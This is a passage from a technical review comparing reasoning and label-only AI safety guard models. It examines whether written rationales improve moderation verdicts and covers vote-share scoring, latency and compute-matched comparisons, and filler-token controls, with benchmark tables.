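The share of inputs on which the early probe agrees with the final verdict would be more informative than the flat average, especially among inputs where the guard's direct verdict differs from the final one. The earliest reading also comes after the guard has begun its rationale, and the opening words may already reveal the conclusion. GPT-4o knew the correct labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's training rationales, so a guard trained on them could easily learn to state its conclusion early.

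A probe may also find information that the guard does not use. For example, an early state might encode that a message mentions weapons before the guard has determined whether the writer is a novelist or a buyer. Because messages that mention weapons are often labeled harmful, a probe could seem to predict the verdict by detecting only the topic.

Chegini and colleagues measured the verdict more directly by stopping the rationale after each token, adding the opening of the verdict field, and reading the probability of "Unsafe". In one example from ToxicChat, Llama 3 8B without guard training gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of the rationale and 99% by the end, so the rationale changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

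The reported averages also rise toward certainty, both for general-purpose models and for the fine-tuned guard. But they include only safe items that the model ended up flagging, and this selection would produce a rising curve even if rationales had no overall tendency to raise the probability. Suppose the probability starts at 50% on every item, then moves to 0% on half of them and to 100% on the other half. The average over all items stays at 50%, but the average over the flagged items rises to 100%. A fair test would also include harmful items and the safe items that the model cleared.

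A rise in confidence also doesn't always change the verdict. At the default threshold, an item that goes from 60% to 99% keeps the same verdict. The averages don't show how many false alarms started below 50%, as the ToxicChat example did.

Na's and Apple's results can therefore both be true. A guard may recognize most benchmark inputs as harmful or harmless almost at once, which gives stable averages and low flip rates. Its rationale may still change the verdict on a minority of harder inputs. Those harder inputs matter most for accuracy, because a rationale can't improve a verdict that is already right.

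#### Tests that would separate the explanations

Apple's method of stopping the rationale early could help settle whether the rationale improves accuracy, if researchers applied it to every input in a test set. They would record the guard's verdict before the rationale, at several points during it, and at the end, then score each verdict against the label. The change in accuracy from the first verdict to the last would show how much, if at all, the rationale helped on that test. Researchers should first train the guard on direct verdicts and shortened rationales, so that an unfamiliar format doesn't lower its early scores.

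Corrupting a rationale would test whether the verdict depends on its content. In the tiger exchange, a researcher could replace "the reply encourages theft" with "the reply warns against theft" and run the guard again to get its verdict. A changed verdict would mean the sentence had affected it, while an unchanged one would mean the guard was relying on the exchange instead.

The edit should change a supporting observation and leave any stated conclusion alone. A guard trained on rationales that always agree with their labels may copy its verdict from the conclusion, so editing the conclusion would reveal little about the role of the reasoning. Changing an unimportant sentence in the same way would serve as a control. Even a clear effect would show only that the rationale influences the verdict, since the guard might have reached the same verdict without writing one. Early stopping is still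 needed to test whether the rationale helps.

Images would be a good place to start, because the evidence there is especially hard to interpret. Na found that GuardReasoner-VL gave image tokens only about 6% of its attention when it produced its verdict, compared with 47% if it had spread its attention evenly. He suggests that a rationale that hardly draws on the image can't add much. But the guard might have used the image while writing the rationale and then relied on its own description for the verdict, in which case corrupting the description should change the verdict. Na acknowledges that attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, so a test that changes the text would be more convincing.

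### Vote share as a score

Counting votes also produces a score. If seven of ten rationales end in a harmful verdict, the vote share is 0.7, and an operator can set a threshold on it. The vote share estimates the probability of a harmful verdict averaged over all the rationales the guard might write:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{harmful} \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k.$$

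Here $x$ is the input, $r$ is a rationale, $K$ is the number of samples, and $v_k$ is 1 if sample $k$ ends in a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise.

The usual score for a reasoning guard is $P(\text{harmful} \mid x, r)$ for one sampled rationale. That score leaves out uncertainty about which rationale the guard would generate, so it can be close to 0 or 1 even when another rationale would have led to the opposite verdict. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at 0 or 1. Averaging scores over several rationales could capture some of the missing uncertainty.

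An operator could also average the probabilities instead of counting verdicts, which keeps any differences in confidence between samples. For GuardReasoner-VL, the two methods would give almost the same result because its probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1.

Voting can add little detail when a guard's verdicts are stable. If two verdicts differ on 2.5% of inputs, five samples will produce a split vote on only 4.7% to 6.3% of all inputs. On every other input, the vote share is exactly 0 or 1. In the 1,000-message example, the guard raises 40 false alarms, but a 1% false positive rate allows nine. Between 47 and 63 messages would have split votes. If fewer than 31 of the false alarms were among them, more than nine would be unanimous, and any vote-share threshold that met the limit would flag nothing. The operator would then need a second score to rank the unanimous cases, such as the guard's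 probability without a rationale.

Vote share can help only if the guard's rationales lead to different verdicts on the inputs it gets wrong. Evidence from outside moderation suggests that they sometimes do. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) uses vote share and six other signals, including answer length, to predict which of a model's voted answers are right. On 100 items, the combined score has an AUROC of 0.833. The model is right on 62 of the 100 items, and on 47 of the 50 that the score ranks most reliable. The published result doesn't separate vote share's contribution from that of the other signals.

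A score that ranks items well overall may still perform poorly under a strict false positive limit. Chegini and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's stated confidence ranked items much as its token probabilities did, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, but gave much lower recall at a 1% false positive rate, apparently because so many items tied. Vote share also produces many ties, since with five samples it can take only six values. More samples would allow finer thresholds but require more compute per verdict, and they wouldn't separate inputs the guard consistently gets wrong from those it consistently gets right.

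No one appears to have published a test of a guard's vote share at a 1% false positive rate. Such a test could draw perhaps 20 rationales per benchmark item from an existing reasoning guard, then compare recall using the vote share, the average verdict probability, the score from a single rationale, and the score without a rationale. The score without a rationale is the most important baseline, because a label-only guard can provide a graded score without any sampling. When Na's label-only image-and-text guard set aside the half of the cases on which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

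## Model size and inference compute compared on equal terms

Writing a rationale takes computation that a label-only guard doesn't use. An operator could use the same computation to run a larger label-only guard, or several of them. If that raised accuracy just as much, a reasoning guard's higher score would show only that more computation helps. Comparing these options requires a common measure of computation, and published estimates of the computation needed for a rationale range from under 3 to 150 times that of a label-only verdict.

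### Why the published cost ratios differ

Liu and colleagues report one of the smallest ratios of reasoning to label-only latency. GuardReasoner 8B generates 260 tokens per query and takes 35.77 ms, while their label-only 8B guard generates 17 tokens and takes 13.87 ms. Sreedhar and colleagues report 19 ms for label-only guards. Full rationales add 170.7% to that time, and one-sentence rationales add 34.9%. Na reports a much larger ratio, with the image-and-text guard GuardReasoner-VL 3B taking 10.12 seconds per verdict and his label-only guard, ResponseGuard, taking 67.6 ms.

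Three other papers fall in between. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, a guard that writes an argument that the prompt is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. *RealGuard* and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* both timed GuardReasoner 8B alongside label-only guards from other developers.

| Reasoning guard | Label-only guard | Set-up | With rationale | Without | Ratio |
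|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | Same base | One H100 GPU, vLLM serving software | 36 ms | 14 ms | 2.6 |
| NVIDIA's Llama 8B guard | NVIDIA's label-only guard | Eight A100 GPUs, vLLM | 51 ms | 19 ms | 2.7 |
| ARBITER | Non-reasoning baseline | One H100 | 664 ms | 67 ms | 9.9 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B | Batches of eight | 792 ms | 64 ms | 12.5 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | One H100 | 4,408 ms | 111 ms | 40 |
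| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | ResponseGuard 2B | One RTX A6000 GPU | 10,120 ms | 68 ms | 150 |

GuardReasoner 8B appears three times, at 36, 792 and 4,408 ms per query. The fastest and slowest times come from the same type of GPU, so the way the evaluators ran the model changed its time by a factor of more than 100.

Batching (processing several queries together) probably explains most of this. A GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each token of the rationale, and with a single query this takes much longer than the arithmetic. With 50 queries in a batch, the GPU can generate a token for all 50 from one read. A label-only guard gains less from batching because it already processes all the tokens of its input together.

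*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* shows how batching changes a speed comparison when the models and GPU stay the same. It compares ARBITER with LR-Guard, which replaces ARBITER's written rationale with latent tokens. Going from single queries to batches of 50 cut the average time to a decision from 9,360 ms to 558 ms for ARBITER and from 70 ms to 25 ms for LR-Guard, so the ratio between them fell from 133 to 23.

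Averaging time over a batch understates how long each user waits. At an average of 558 ms per query, a batch of 50 takes about 28 seconds, and nobody in the batch gets a verdict much sooner than that. GuardReasoner's 36 ms must also be an average over many simultaneous queries, because processing one query that fast would mean generating a token every 0.14 ms, whereas the slowest measurement of the same model works out at about 15 ms per token. The average is useful for estimating GPU costs, but if an operator holds back each reply until the guard has finished, the relevant figure is the full wait.

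The comparison also depends on which label-only guard is used. Llama Guard 3 generates about four tokens and ResponseGuard generates none, while Liu and colleagues' label-only guard generates 17, one at a time. ResponseGuard is also smaller than the reasoning guard it is compared with.

### Counting arithmetic

Counting arithmetic operations avoids the dependence on hardware and batching. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a verdict from a guard with $N$ parameters takes roughly

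$$2N\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}})$$

operations, where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens. This leaves out part of the cost of attention, which grows with the length of the text but is small for short inputs.

Suppose the instructions and the exchange together take 400 tokens. An 8B reasoning guard that writes 260 tokens processes 660, and a label-only guard of the same size that writes 17 processes 417. The reasoning guard therefore does 1.6 times as much arithmetic. A label-only guard with about 13 billion parameters would do the same amount of arithmetic as the reasoning guard.

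| Input tokens | Arithmetic with a rationale, relative to labels only | Label-only guard with the same arithmetic as an 8B reasoning guard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 times | 25B |
| 400 | 1.6 times | 13B |
| 2,000 | 1.1 times | 9B |

When the prompt contains a long conversation or policy, generating the rationale adds relatively little compute, so a label-only guard matched on compute is only slightly larger than the reasoning guard.

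Short rationales show the largest gap between added arithmetic and added time. NVIDIA's one-sentence rationales average about 15 tokens. They would add 4% to the arithmetic in the 400-token example but added 35% to the measured time.

Na estimates that his 395-million-parameter encoder, LeanGuard, needs about 100 times less inference compute than a 1B reasoning guard. The estimate comes from this formula, where $T$ is the number of tokens the reasoning guard writes:

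$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of encoder}} \gtrsim (T+1) \times \frac{1.24\text{ billion}}{0.395\text{ billion}}.$$

The formula counts a full pass over the input for every generated token. Serving software normally avoids this recomputation through key-value caching, which keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory. The model then only has to process the new token at each step, so the formula overstates the compute used.

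The difference is large. GuardReasoner 1B writes about 254 tokens per query, for which the formula gives a ratio of 800. (Na's figure of 100 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.) With caching and a 400-token input, the ratio is

$$\frac{1.24 \times (400 + 254)}{0.395 \times 400} \approx 5.$$

The larger model multiplies compute by about 3, and the rationale multiplies it by 1.6. In his later paper on image-and-text guards, Na acknowledges that caching makes this kind of formula an upper bound. The encoder could still return its verdict 100 times sooner when a server handles one query at a time, but that would save time, not arithmetic.

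Whether two guards use equal resources depends on the measure. In Liu and colleagues' timings, the label-only 8B guard takes 13.87 ms and the 1B reasoning guard takes 26.55 ms. An operator with limited time could choose the larger model and finish in about half the time. But the larger model does four times as much arithmetic on a 400-token input. It also needs more memory for its weights, which could rule it out on a phone or a robot.

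### What a larger guard buys

GuardReasoner's published average rises from 81.75 at 1B to 82.50 at 3B and 84.09 at 8B. Refusal detection accounts for 1.3 of the 1.6 points gained from 3B to 8B, but the 3B guard does worse than the 1B guard on that task, so the gain isn't clear evidence that size helps. On prompt harm and response harm, the 8B guard is only 0.3 and 0.4 points better than the 3B guard.

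*RealGuard* tested GuardReasoner and the label-only Qwen3Guard at three sizes each, with the same tests and the same timing method.

| Guard | Size | F1 | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 1B | 81.67 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 82.52 | 622 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 8B | 83.95 | 792 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 82.98 | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84.52 | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 84.50 | 64 ms |

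Qwen3Guard gains 1.5 points from 0.6B to 4B parameters and nothing from 4B to 8B. Its 4B version scores slightly higher than GuardReasoner 8B, though it has half the parameters and generates no rationale.

These Qwen3Guard scores use the "loose" mapping, which counts the model's "controversial" label as harmless. Under the "strict" mapping, which counts it as harmful, the scores are 81.17, 82.91 and 82.82. The 4B guard then falls a point behind GuardReasoner 8B, but increasing size beyond 4B still brings no gain. The two families also differ in training data, so the table is better evidence of how much size helps within each family than of how much rationales help.

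If a label-only guard gains nothing between 4B and 8B, it probably wouldn't gain much between 8B and 13B either. The extra compute used to generate a rationale would then be a weak explanation for a reasoning guard's higher score on standard tests, since using the same compute to run a larger model would barely raise the score. There is also little gain to explain, because rationales added at most about two points on these tests in the better-controlled comparisons of guards with the same base model.

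Meta's Llama Guard 4, a label-only guard with 12 billion parameters, is close to the matched size. *RealGuard* reports lower scores for it than for the 8B Llama Guard 3, by 3.3 points on prompts and 0.7 on responses. The two guards come from different generations and were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Sreedhar and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison at nearly equal arithmetic:

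| Guard | Standard tests | Custom policies | Relative arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4B, full rationale | 83.0 | 83.4 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4B, one sentence | 83.2 | 84.0 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4B, labels only | 80.7 | 83.1 | 0.50 |

The last column is calculated for a 400-token input and a 17-token verdict. On standard tests, adding one sentence of reasoning to the 4B guard helps as much as switching to the 8B guard, and adds very little computation. On custom policies, the label-only 8B guard performs slightly better than the 4B guard with reasoning.

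That makes a short rationale look like an efficient use of compute, but Gemma and Llama are different model families, and the 4B label-only guard may have been unusually weak, since label-only training lowered Gemma's scores on two tests. A comparison with a label-only Gemma guard that has twice the parameters would be much more convincing.

### Small label-only guards against larger reasoning guards

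LeanGuard averages 82.90 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.26. This is 0.85 points above Na's score for GuardReasoner 1B, roughly level with the published score for the 3B version, and 1.2 points below the published score for the 8B version. When Na trained the encoder for longer, it scored 83.37.

LeanGuard also reads only a limited amount of text, and a version limited to 512 tokens already matches GuardReasoner 1B. Na suggests that most of the benchmark items are short or have their decisive content near the beginning. An operator who screens long conversations can't assume the same result.

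LeanGuard's success comes partly from its architecture and pretraining. Na's label-only Llama guard has three times as many parameters and trained on the same examples, but scores about 1.5 points lower. Neither guard writes a rationale. LeanGuard is an encoder that reads the text in both directions, has newer pretraining, and had all its weights updated, while the Llama guard used adapters. Together, these differences changed the score far more than removing the rationale did on the Llama base model.

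Na's ResponseGuard extends the comparison to images. It encodes the request, the response and any image as a single vector, then compares that vector with learned reference vectors for safe and harmful content. It was trained on the same 123,093 examples as GuardReasoner-VL, but without their rationales.

| Test group | ResponseGuard 2B | GuardReasoner-VL 3B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, text | 79.71 | 78.83 | +0.88 |
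| Responses, text and image | 71.60 | 71.19 | +0.41 |
| Responses, all | 77.31 | 76.56 | +0.75 |
| Prompts, text | 77.76 | 78.74 | −0.98 |
| Prompts, image only | 65.52 | 70.93 | −5.41 |
| Prompts, text and image | 82.41 | 86.47 | −4.06 |
| Prompts, all | 75.91 | 78.71 | −2.80 |

ResponseGuard's lead over the reasoning guard on responses is small. Na applied the same label-only approach to another 2B model, SmolGuard, which scores 76.69 on responses and 75.25 on prompts. Changing the base model therefore changes the response score by 0.62 points, nearly as much as that lead. Increasing SmolGuard's size from 500 million to 2 billion parameters has a larger effect, adding 1.9 points on responses and 3.0 on prompts.

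Most of the reasoning guard's advantage on prompts comes from images. Na suspects that image perception limits both guards, because their vision components stayed frozen during training, but a shared limit can't by itself explain why one guard does better. The vision components may differ in quality, or describing the image in words may help GuardReasoner-VL. The second explanation fits the results for its Eco variant, which writes less and lost about four points on image-only prompts.

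On text, a speed advantage can matter more than a point of F1. ResponseGuard can give about 150 verdicts in the time GuardReasoner-VL takes to give one, so it can check an assistant's answer after every sentence. In Na's streaming test, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. At that threshold, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which most operators would find unacceptable.

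ResponseGuard's scores, like LeanGuard's, show that a guard can do this well without a rationale, but they don't show how the larger reasoning guard would score without its rationale.

### A larger model or an ensemble at equal cost

The most direct control would be to train two models from the same family, a smaller one with rationales and a larger one on labels alone, with sizes chosen so that both use the same inference compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family would suit this because it includes 7B and 14B models. None of the studies discussed here includes such an experiment on trained guards.

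Chegini and colleagues' results for general-purpose models come closest to comparing model size and inference compute on equal terms, since they tested several sizes of Qwen2.5 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning increases the arithmetic about as much as doubling the model size does when the rationale is about as long as the input.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
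| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning on | 78.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning off | 79.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning on | 81.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning off | 80.5 | 36.1 |

The 14B model without reasoning is more accurate than the 7B model with it, but the 14B model with reasoning is more accurate than the 32B model without it. In both comparisons, the larger model without reasoning has higher recall at 1% false positives. An operator who has to keep false alarms rare would therefore do better to use the computation for a larger model than for reasoning. These models had no guard training, which could change the result.

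Another way to use the computation is to run an ensemble that averages the scores of several label-only guards. The gain depends on how often the guards make different mistakes. Averaging also produces a finer-grained score, which might help under a strict limit on false positives.

With a 400-token input, generating the rationale adds only 60% to the arithmetic of an 8B reasoning guard, so the same arithmetic could not run two label-only guards of that size. It could run about 33 copies of LeanGuard, and the arithmetic of the 1B reasoning guard could run about five. The members of an ensemble can run at the same time on separate GPUs, so the user need not wait longer. Na has already trained LeanGuard with three random seeds, so a three-member ensemble would need no new training, but Na reports only the average F1 of the three. A fair comparison should also consider voting over several rationales,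 which gives the reasoning guard a similar benefit but takes much more compute.

### Extra tokens without a rationale

A larger model or an ensemble can match the compute used by a rationale, but both change the guard. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the verdict, add compute without changing the guard's size or adding reasoning text. If a guard did as well with filler tokens as with a rationale of the same length, the content of the rationale wouldn't matter.

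*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used this test on a general-purpose model. It replaced the model's reasoning with strings of "..." tokens, from none up to the length of the longest reasoning sampled for the question. The filler didn't reproduce the benefit of the reasoning. *Think before you speak* (2023) argues that a model first has to learn to use such tokens, and its own "pause" tokens helped most when they were part of pretraining. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) instead adds tokens the model already knows, with no extra training.

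In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), models trained on suitable data did better with filler tokens than without them on certain problems whose parts can be worked out in parallel. Moderation may have some of this structure, because a guard can check a message against each content category separately. The extra computation that added tokens allow is therefore a serious alternative explanation for a gain from rationales. To test it, a study would have to train the guard with filler first.

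The experiment would need three guards trained from the same base model on the same labeled examples. One would output only a label, one would write a rationale before its label, and one would have filler of the same length as the rationale before its label. The filler guard would do the same amount of arithmetic as the reasoning guard, but with fewer sequential steps, because filler tokens are fixed in advance and the model can process them all at once. The reasoning guard generates its tokens one at a time, so later tokens can build on earlier conclusions. If it scored higher than the filler guard, the cause could therefore be either the meaning of its text or the extra sequential steps.

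No guard study here includes this control, but latent-reasoning guards provide two partial substitutes. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* varied the number of wordless steps its guard, CoLaGuard 8B, takes before giving a verdict. The scores are unweighted averages over harm tests.

| Latent steps | F1 | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 | 236 ms |
| 2 | 82.31 | 256 ms |
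| 4 | 82.43 | 294 ms |
| 6 | 83.78 | 342 ms |

CoLaGuard scores 2.9 points higher with six steps than with none, and it writes no rationale in either case. But it was never trained to give a verdict directly after the input, so its score at zero steps probably understates what a guard trained to do that could achieve. The steps also differ from meaningless filler, because they gradually replaced written rationales during training.

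A second result from the same paper suggests that a guard's score depends on more than the amount of computation. A version of CoLaGuard that feeds each internal state into the next step in a simpler way scored 81.82 with the same six steps, two points below the original.

LR-Guard is closer to the filler design. It appends the same 32 learned tokens to every input and processes them in one pass. It scores higher than ARBITER on six of nine combinations of training and test data. However, its training pushes the internal states at those tokens to resemble ARBITER's states during reasoning and to hold enough information to reconstruct ARBITER's text. Swapping in the states from a message with the opposite label generally made the guard less confident in the correct verdict, so the states carry information about the particular message.

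Training LR-Guard's 32 tokens on labels alone, without ARBITER's states or text, would give a control in which the tokens are only filler. If this control scored as well as the original LR-Guard, the extra token positions would be enough to explain the result. Any drop in score would measure what the guard learned from ARBITER's reasoning.
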